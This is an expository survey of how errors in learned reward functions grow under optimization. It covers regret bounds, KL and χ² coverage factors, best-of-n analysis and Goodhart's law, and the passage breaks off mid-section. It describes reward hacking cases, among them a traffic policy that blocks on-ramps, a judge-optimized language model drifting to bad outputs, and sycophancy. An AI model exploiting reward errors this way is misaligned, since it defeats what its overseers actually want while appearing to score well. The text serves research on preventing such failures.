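# How errors in an inferred reward grow when the reward is optimized

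## Inferred rewards, policies and regret

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. Reinforcement learning methods search for behaviour with a high total reward. Nobody can write down the right function for many tasks. For example, it is hard to specify scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors. Designers therefore often estimate a reward by watching people do the task, or by asking them which of two attempts is better, and fitting a function that would explain the behaviour or the answers. They then train a system to score highly on the estimate.

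An inferred reward always contains some error, and how much the error matters depends on the training. The inferred reward can be nearly right on ordinary behaviour and badly wrong on the behaviour that maximizes it. Behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the inferred reward overestimates it, and a search for high scores finds both kinds.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe an example of this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained an agent to play the video game Pong using a reward fitted to comparisons between short clips of play. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the fitted reward sometimes captured only part of the true one, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long volleys.

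*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a starker example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving the two are correlated. A policy trained on average speed alone blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. True reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,400. A designer could have written that proxy by hand, but optimizing a learned reward for a chatbot also lowered the true score, from 16.37 to 9.16. That true score came from a larger reward model used as the ground truth.

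### Decision processes, returns and occupancy

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ an agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on those two. A starting distribution fixes where the agent begins. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. The return of a policy under a reward function $R$ is the expected discounted sum

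$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

It helps to separate what a policy does from how good that is. The occupancy measure records the first part:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front makes $\mu_\pi$ sum to one. It is an ordinary probability distribution over state-action pairs, and swapping the order of the sums in the return gives

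$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ turns an average error of 0.01 per step into an error of 1 in the return. Papers differ in where they put the factor $1-\gamma$. Laidlaw and colleagues also multiply the return by it, so that the return equals the plain average. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out of the occupancy measure, which then sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Combining a bound from one paper with a measurement from the other therefore requires converting between the two conventions.

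Write $R$ for the true reward, what the person actually wants, and $\hat R$ for the inferred one. Because the return is linear in the reward,

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat R - R]}{1-\gamma}.$$

When the inferred reward $\hat R$ is used to evaluate a policy, the error in the evaluation is the reward error averaged over that policy's behaviour. Training changes the policy's behaviour, so the average changes too, even if $\hat R$ stays fixed. A low error on the demonstrator's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the error on the optimized policy's behaviour.

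A chatbot that answers single prompts is a one-step case of the same setup. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, $\gamma$ is 0, and the denominator is 1.

### Inferring a reward from choices

To get from behaviour to reward, one needs an assumption about how people act given what they want: a human model. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

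$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the person picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta \cdot \text{gap}})$, where the gap is the difference between their $Q$ values. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. At $\beta = 0$, the probability is 50% whatever the gap.

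Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one formula covers many kinds of evidence, as long as the options the person was choosing among are specified. In a comparison, the options are the two attempts on the screen, while in a demonstration they are implicit and include everything the person could have done instead. A demonstration therefore carries more information than a single comparison, but nobody observes its set of options, so the designer may assume the wrong one. Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for the exponential form. Among all the ways of choosing whose average reward falls short of the best by a given amount, the Boltzmann rule is the most random, so it adds the least beyond the assumed shortfall. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower $\beta$.

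Reward inference uses the formula in reverse, working from observed choices to the rewards behind them. A Bayesian starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on each choice. More often, researchers find the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable (maximum likelihood). Suppose someone prefers answer A to answer B in 73 of 100 trials. The best-fitting value of $\beta$ times the reward gap between A and B is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. A careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with mild ones fit the data equally well, so analysts usually fix $\beta$ by convention. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves every comparison unchanged, so reward models for chatbots have no natural zero.

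Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network in this way to judgements on clips one or two seconds long, scoring each clip by the sum of its predicted rewards. Unlike the plain Boltzmann model, theirs assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. No predicted preference can then exceed 95%, however large the gap between the clips' scores, which fits the fact that people make mistakes even on easy questions.

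For demonstrations, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, distinguish the policy the person actually follows from the one the analyst assumes. The two differ if, for example, the person is short-sighted or misunderstands the controls, and maximum likelihood estimation then treats the resulting mistakes as evidence of preferences. More data of the same kind will not correct this error, but it does help with the other common source of error, a lack of actions or judgments from some part of the space.

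### Regret and the reference policy

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy that someone chose using the inferred one. The regret is

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi),$$

the true return that the error in the reward has cost. In real use nobody can compute it, because nobody has $R$. Experimenters get round this by appointing a truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges, called it the gold reward, and trained smaller models on its verdicts.

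Regret depends on the environment as well as on the two rewards. Researchers often infer a reward, rather than copy the person's behavior, so that they can use it in a new environment. Hong and colleagues point out that the dynamics of some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards. They conclude that performance cannot be bounded without some knowledge of where the reward will be used.

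In practice, it is often better to compare the result of optimizing $\hat R$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ than with the best policy, since the realistic alternative to optimizing is to leave things as they are. The reference policy is a known behaviour, used as the starting point for optimization or as a baseline for judging the result. For a chatbot, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues count optimization as harmful, which they call reward hacking, when the result earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps that threshold.

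A policy can have substantial regret and still improve on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues used a simulator of insulin dosing in which the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the reference policy, −599.0 after unrestrained optimization of the proxy, and −43.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. If the last is roughly the best available, the policy optimized for the proxy has a regret of about 556 and is also far worse than the reference policy. A policy at −60 would have a regret of about 17 but would still be worth adopting, because it beats the reference policy.

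### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

If the inferred reward is reliable near the reference policy, one wants to know how far away the optimized policy has moved. Two measures dominate the literature, and both start from the ratio of the new probability to the old. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, and the χ² divergence averages the ratio itself:

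$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right], \qquad \chi^2(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - 1.$$

Suppose a reference policy gives a normal answer 99% of the time and a strange one 1% of the time. If optimization raises the strange answer to 10%, the KL divergence is 0.14 and the χ² divergence is 0.82. At 50%, they are 1.6 and 24. If the strange answer instead starts at 0.1% and rises to 50%, the KL divergence is still only 2.8, but the χ² divergence is 249. So a policy can have a modest KL divergence even when half its answers are ones the reference policy almost never gave. An inferred reward has the least data on those answers. Both divergences are infinite if the new policy does something the reference policy never does.

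In problems with many steps, one also has to choose between comparing policies' action distributions and comparing their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Two policies can choose nearly the same actions in every state and still end up in very different states. In the insulin simulator, slightly smaller doses carried patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures detects this difference. For chatbots that respond to a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

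### Best-of-n

The simplest way to optimize an inferred reward needs no training. Draw $n$ responses from the reference policy, score them all with $\hat R$, and keep the highest. This is best-of-$n$ sampling, and its distance from the reference policy has a neat formula. Rank all possible responses by inferred reward and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in that ranking. For a single draw $u$ is uniform. For the best of $n$ draws its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of new probability to old. The average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so

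$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The same density gives a χ² divergence of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$.

| n | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Its counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. For any $n$, best-of-$n$ can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the formula already gives 1.4 at $n = 10$. The formula overshoots because the same response can be drawn more than once. If no response has probability above $\delta$, the overshoot is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is negligible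 for paragraphs of text at moderate $n$ but can be large for one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) showed that the KL formula is exact when the rewards vary continuously and no two responses tie, and that the χ² expression is also an upper bound in general.

### Optimization strength and Goodhart's law

"Optimization strength" means how far someone has pushed the policy toward high inferred reward, and a different parameter controls it in each setting. In small decision problems, Karwowski and colleagues use a temperature $\alpha$. The policy picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, so a high temperature gives near-random behaviour and a temperature near zero gives full maximization. (This is the same Boltzmann formula used earlier for the person, now applied to the machine.) Their second version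 adds $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, or randomness, to the reward. In best-of-$n$, the parameter is $n$. For language models, it is often the weight $\lambda$ on a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy, and the optimal policy then has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\hat R/\lambda)$.

KL divergence is a good measure of optimization for one method in one setting, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without optimizing the reward further. Reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ matched more closely when Gao and colleagues compared them by inferred reward.

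Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The economist Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, where he helped to estimate a relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates that broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that such relations were failing in most developed countries, and worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to watch. He joked about this in a footnote to *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, his paper for a 1975 conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney.

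Goodhart's law has a more specific form for inferred rewards. As optimization gets stronger, true reward at first rises along with inferred reward, then peaks and falls while inferred reward keeps rising. Optimization past that peak is called overoptimization. This pattern is not guaranteed. Depending on which of several kinds of Goodhart effect is involved, some inferred rewards are safe to maximize, while optimizing others does harm from the first step.

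Anyone about to optimize an inferred reward has to decide how wrong it could be and where, how strongly to optimize it, and what safeguard to add, such as a stopping rule, a penalty for leaving the reference policy or a deliberately low estimate of the reward. The location of an error matters because an error does no harm on behaviour that the new policy never reaches, while even a small one may do a lot of harm on behaviour that the policy repeats at every step. These decisions also interact. Suppose the inferred reward wildly overrates a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so this one would remain very rare, whereas reinforcement learning with no penalty could end up giving it to every prompt.

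## Bounding the policy loss from a reward error

The simplest guarantee assumes that the inferred reward $\hat R$ differs from the true reward $R$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, including those that appear in no data set. A policy that optimizes $\hat R$ can then lose only a limited amount of true return, and the proof is short.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Take any policy $\pi$. The difference between its inferred and true returns is the reward error averaged over its occupancy measure, divided by $1-\gamma$. An average of numbers between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ also lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so

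$$|J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

To get from here to regret, add and subtract the inferred returns of the best policy $\pi^*$ and the chosen policy $\hat\pi$:

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J_R(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)}_{\text{error at the best policy}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat R}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{at most zero}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)}_{\text{error at the chosen policy}}.$$

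The middle difference cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest inferred return of any policy. Each of the two error terms is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

So regret can arise because the inferred reward underestimates the best policy's return or overestimates the chosen policy's return. Training rarely finds the exact maximum. If $\hat\pi$ falls short of the highest inferred return by $\delta$, the middle difference is at most $\delta$, and the bound grows by $\delta$.

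The same argument, with the reference policy in place of $\pi^*$, shows that the true gain over the reference policy is at least the inferred gain minus $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Anyone who trusts $\varepsilon$ can use this bound, since the inferred gain is observable.

No better regret bound follows from $\varepsilon$ alone. Suppose an agent chooses once between two states, A and B, which it can never leave. The true reward is $2\varepsilon$ per step in A, starting with the choice itself, and zero in B. The inferred reward is $\varepsilon$ in both, so its error is $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Since the inferred rewards are tied, the agent may choose B, and its regret is then $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the regret is 2. Nearly the same regret is possible without a tie. If the true reward in A is slightly less than $2\varepsilon$, an inferred reward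 with the same maximum error can rank B strictly higher.

The bound $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ should be compared with the difference in return between the available policies. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the policies use that whole range, returns span 100 and a regret of 2 is 2% of that span. In the two-state problem returns span only 2, so the same regret means the agent loses everything it could have gained. The difference can also be small in a task with large rewards, if the agent receives most of the reward whatever it does. A walking robot may collect 0.9 per step just for staying upright, so a good gait can earn only a little more than a poor one.

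The bound can also overstate the policy loss. Adding 5 to every reward gives $\varepsilon = 5$ but changes no decision. Subtracting the right constant from $\hat R$ before applying the bound fixes this, and $\varepsilon$ is then half the difference between the largest and smallest errors. Doubling every reward also changes no decision. Some distances between rewards, such as those *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes, ignore both kinds of change.

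The larger difficulty is that the bound requires the proxy to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is off by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, so no useful $\varepsilon$ exists. In their traffic simulator, a car can wait on a blocked ramp indefinitely, and the true penalty for the wait has no upper limit.

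### Errors that are small on average

Fitting a reward to data controls the average error on those data. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the root-mean-square error under the reference policy's occupancy measure:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat R - R)^2\big].$$

A different policy $\pi$ visits the same states and actions in different proportions. Its error follows in three steps:

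$$\begin{aligned}
(1-\gamma)\,|J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)| &\le \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[|\hat R - R|\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\,|\hat R - R|\right] \\
&\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\;\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line is a change of measure. It rewrites an average over the new policy's behaviour as a weighted average over the reference policy's, which works only if the reference policy sometimes does everything that the new one does. The third line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Averaging the squared ratio under the reference policy is the same as averaging the plain ratio under the new one, which gives $1 + \chi^2$. So

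$$|J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}})}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The quantity $1+\chi^2$ measures coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the policy does. It is 1 for the reference policy and grows as coverage gets worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality for single prompts and calls this quantity the coverage coefficient, $C$. The paper's $\chi^2$ has an extra factor of one half, so its constants need converting before use here.

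The factor can be very large. In a one-step problem, the $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. If a policy always produces one outcome to which the reference policy gives probability $p$, the ratio on that outcome is $1/p$, so the factor is $1/\sqrt{p}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound on the error is 10. An inferred reward can be this wrong. If it is perfect on every other outcome and overrates this one by 10, its mean squared error is $10^{-6} \times 100 = 10^{-4}$, whose square root is $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

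For any policy with finite $\chi^2$, some pattern of errors makes the inequality exact. This worst pattern is an overestimate proportional to $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, so the inferred reward is most inflated where optimization has increased probability by the largest factor. Errors scattered at random would partly cancel, but optimization tends to produce something closer to the worst pattern, because overestimates are one reason it adds probability to an outcome. A known reward range also caps the error. If the true and inferred rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the return error in a one-step problem cannot exceed 1.

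Best-of-$n$ keeps the error factor finite by design. Without ties, $1+\chi^2 = n^2/(2n-1)$, so the factor is close to $\sqrt{n/2}$. Increasing $n$ from 100 to 10,000 raises the factor from about 7 to 71, but raises the KL divergence only from 3.6 to 8.2. The KL divergence alone does not determine the factor, as a comparison with policies concentrated on rare responses shows.

| Policy | KL divergence | Error factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ |
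|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Best-of-200 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 8.2 | 71 |
| Gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, otherwise unchanged | 0.08 | 10 |
| Always gives that response | 13.8 | 1,000 |

Best-of-200 and the policy that gives one strange answer in a hundred have the same error factor, although their KL divergences differ by a factor of about 50. This mismatch is the main theoretical argument for penalizing χ² instead of KL.

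### Why held-out accuracy cannot certify a reward

The usual check on an inferred reward is its accuracy on held-out data. This test estimates $\varepsilon$, or a similar quantity, on the distribution that supplied the data. Skalse and colleagues observe that it can guarantee accuracy only on that distribution, and that optimizing the reward necessarily shifts the distribution. The bound also contains a coverage factor, which the test does not measure and which depends on a policy that may not exist yet.

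A high correlation does not help much. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for an inferred reward whose correlation with the true one is $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour. With each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, they show that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{inferred gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose that $r = 0.9$ and that inferred rewards for responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. Best-of-16 raises the inferred reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66. For best-of-100, the inferred gain is 2.51 but the subtracted term is 3.06, so the formula no longer guarantees any true gain.

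Optimization can do harm here, though the lapsed guarantee does not prove that it will. For example, a true reward can have a correlation of 0.9 with the inferred one even though best-of-100 scores 0.6 standard deviations worse on it than a single random draw. This true reward rises with the inferred one up to about the 96th percentile, then falls, and drops below its average in roughly the top 1% of responses. Best-of-100 usually picks a response from that top 1%, whereas a random test sample consists almost entirely of responses on which the two rewards agree.

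*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same flaw. Developers optimize a language model against a cheap judge, such as another language model, because expert review costs too much. One output is good, with true reward 0, and $K$ outputs are bad, with true reward −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives each bad one a positive reward $m$. The reference policy produces bad outputs with total probability $q$, so the judge's mean squared error on that policy's outputs is $q(1+m)^2$.

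With $q = 0.001$ and $m = 1$, that is 0.004, and a test set of 500 ordinary outputs has a 61% chance of containing no bad outputs. Optimizing the judge's score with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{m/\lambda}$, or about 22,000, which raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 96%.

Dandapanthula and colleagues study whether more expert labels could repair the judge before optimization, using a simple rule that corrects the score of each labelled output and leaves the others alone. For $K = 1{,}000$ and the numbers above, their theorem implies that even after 1.8 million labels on ordinary outputs, there is a 95% probability that at least a fifth of the optimized model's outputs are still bad. About 20,000 labels are enough if the labelled outputs are drawn from a distribution the paper calls the envelope, which samples each output in proportion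 to the highest probability it gets from any policy that is optimal for some plausible reward.

The gap depends on the repair rule. The theorem describes flaws that have to be found one at a time, but a real reward model generalizes, so a few labels may correct all the bad outputs if they share a visible feature. In the paper's experiments with clinical notes and a controlled test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, labels on the original model's outputs left the reward hacking in place, while envelope labels reduced it.

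Behaviour can be rare in the data even when each of its steps is common. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses a string of $L$ bits. The string of all zeros has a true expected reward of 1/4, but the agent's model predicts 3/4. Every other string has an expected reward of 1/2, which the model predicts correctly. The agent therefore picks all zeros and loses 1/4 compared with any other choice. If the data consist of random strings, this string is $2^L$ times as frequent under the agent's policy as in the data. At $L = 20$ that ratio is about a million, and the model's root-mean-square error on the data is about 0.0005. Half the bits in the data are zeros, yet the string of all zeros almost never appears. Coverage can therefore shrink exponentially with the number of decisions, and a data set that covers single steps well may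 hardly cover whole plans.

Held-out accuracy is still useful for policies that stay close to the data, where $\chi^2$ is small and the bound is strong. Labels on the optimized policy's own outputs estimate the error at that policy directly, without any coverage factor, but they apply only to that policy. Refitting the reward and training again changes the policy, so the old labels then come from a different distribution. They also give no information about good responses that the policy has learned to avoid.

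### Regret bounds that depend on coverage

Putting the average-error bound into the split of regret gives

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_{\pi^*}\|\mu_{\text{ref}})} + \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_{\hat\pi}\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

This bound can be within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the actual regret. Suppose that in a one-step problem, the best outcome and the chosen outcome both have reference probability $p$, and the inferred reward is too low for the best outcome and too high for the chosen one by the same amount. The regret is then $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$, and the bound is $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$.

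Poor coverage of the best policy causes missed opportunities. In another example from *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, a safe action pays 1/2 on average, and the agent's model of it is exactly right. An untried action truly pays 9/10, but the model predicts 1/10. The agent therefore takes the safe action, never observes a prediction error, and forgoes 0.4 each time. Its data perfectly cover its own behaviour but don't cover the best policy at all. Choosing carefully which old data to label can't always fix this. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that chooses which cases to label from a fixed pool of recorded behaviour. If the best policy depends on a feature that never varies in the pool, no selection strategy can recover that policy's value from the labels alone.

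Poor coverage of the chosen policy leads to the opposite mistake, and here optimization selects for the error. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that simply maximizing a fitted reward can then fail no matter how much data there is. Its example has four actions with true rewards −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Of $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between the first two actions and one is between the second and third. Under the Boltzmann model, the person picks the worse action in that single comparison with probability 27%.

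If that happens, the data contain no other evidence about the feature shared by the first two actions, so maximum likelihood assigns it a positive value when its true value is −1. The fitted reward then ranks the first action above the fourth, which is the best, and the policy loses 1. The expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n$. A held-out set with the same mix of comparisons would consist almost entirely of the pair that the fitted reward predicts well.

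The data in this example do contain enough information for a careful learner. The fourth action differs from the third by the same feature that separates the first from the second, and the learner has $n-1$ comparisons that test that feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered options before maximizing, has regret that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ on this problem. More generally, for rewards linear in $d$ features, they bound its regret by a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ measures how well the comparisons cover the *best* policy. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

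*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares plain maximization with pessimism on one-step problems. For each prompt, it first subtracts the reward's average under the reference policy, which removes constants that don't affect which response is best. If $\varepsilon$ is now the root-mean-square error of the centered rewards, regret is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}-1}$ for plain maximization and $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*-1}$ for pessimism. Here $C^*$ is the reciprocal of the best response's probability under the reference policy, averaged over prompts. $C_{\text{all}}$ is the same average with the best response replaced by the rarest response that some reward function under consideration would rank first.

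Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best response has reference probability 0.1, and the rarest candidate has probability 0.001. The bounds are then 0.06 for pessimism and 0.63 for plain maximization. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.63 guarantees almost nothing. However, the pessimistic rule is harder to use in practice because it requires the reference probabilities and a trustworthy value of $\varepsilon$, which can only be estimated from held-out data.

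These are upper limits. To find out how much of the loss is unavoidable, theorists construct hard problems that defeat every method. Huang and colleagues show that for any algorithm and any coverage coefficient $C$ of at least 16 that the reference policy permits, there is a problem with regret of at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Lee and colleagues prove a similar floor for learners that fit a reward from a finite set of candidates. For every learner, some true reward forces an expected regret of at least

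$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\varepsilon_0\sqrt{C} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2 |\mathcal F|}{N}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the root-mean-square error of the best candidate, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates, $N$ is the number of observations and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The second term vanishes as data accumulate and the first does not. A reward class that cannot express what the person wants has a cost that no amount of data from the same source removes, and poor coverage multiplies it. The dependence on $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ is thus real and not an artefact of the proofs, although the constants, 1/48 against 2, leave a wide range for any particular problem.

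For best-of-$n$, Huang and colleagues give a two-part upper bound on the policy loss. The first part, roughly $R_{\max}C/n$, is the loss from drawing too few responses to include a good one. The second, of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, is the loss from exploiting errors in the reward. They show that the second loss occurs, up to logarithmic factors, even on problems where a good policy has excellent coverage, so good coverage does not protect against choosing too large an $n$.

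They also prove that for every choice of $n$ there is a problem that has a well-covered good policy but on which best-of-$n$ has regret of at least order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, while the best possible method achieves order $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 gives a regret of at least 0.01 for best-of-$n$ and 0.001 for the best method. Best-of-$n$ matches the best rate if $n is well chosen and no response is much more likely under the good policy than under the reference policy. This condition limits the largest ratio between the two probabilities, so it is stricter than requiring a small average ratio.

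A KL penalty changes the picture, because the optimal policy then responds smoothly to the reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues compare the policies that are optimal for the true and the inferred reward under the same penalty weight $\lambda$, and count the penalty as part of the objective. The regret is at most

$$\frac{C_{\max}}{2\lambda}\,\text{Var}(\hat R - R),$$

where the variance is over the labelled distribution and $C_{\max}$ is the largest ratio between the probability of an output under any policy on the path between the two optima and its probability in the labelled data. The error now enters squared. A small reward error shifts the policy slightly, and near the top of a smooth objective a slight shift costs very little.

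With $\lambda = 0.1$, $C_{\max} = 100$ and an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.05, compared with 0.2 from the unpenalized formula at the same coverage. The improvement disappears as $\lambda$ shrinks, because the bound contains $1/\lambda$ and $C_{\max}$ may grow exponentially in $1/\lambda$. The penalized bound is also a weaker guarantee, because it measures loss relative to the best penalized policy, not $\pi^*$.

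The same smoothness explains a result that seems to contradict the four-action example. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, under a coverage condition, a learner can use its fitted preferences without a pessimistic correction and still match the rate that pessimism achieves. The number of comparisons it needs for a regret of $\delta$ grows only as $1/\delta$. The coverage condition rules out data in which only one comparison among thousands provides information about a feature. Plain maximization can therefore work, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about the data that may not hold.

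People often want to take a reward inferred from demonstrations and reuse it in a new environment, which adds a further complication. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who act near-optimally in a source environment and a learner that must act in a target environment with different dynamics. The obvious procedure estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then treats it as fixed, so errors from the source affect the target policy's values to first order. Hao and colleagues propose estimating the reward and learning the target policy jointly, which cancels that first-order effect.

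The joint method requires more of the demonstrations, which have to cover the states and actions that the *target* policy will visit in the new environment. One constant in its bound contains the product of the factors $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the two environments, which is 10,000 if both discount factors are 0.99. The paper gives no lower bound to match these upper bounds. Its experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agree with the predicted advantage of the joint method.

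## Choosing a measure of reward error that predicts policy loss

The bounds so far all depend on the size of $\hat R - R$, which can be a poor guide to policy loss. $R$ and $100R$ are far apart but rank policies identically. For a small positive $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon R$ and $-\varepsilon R$ are close together, but the best policy for one is the worst for the other. The small regret that the uniform bound allows can therefore equal the entire difference in return between the best and worst policies. For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues, which measured error in an inferred reward by Euclidean distance.

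### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

A better measure would ignore any change to a reward that leaves the ranking of policies the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is one such change. The others are easiest to describe for rewards $R(s,a,s')$ that may also depend on the next state $s'$.

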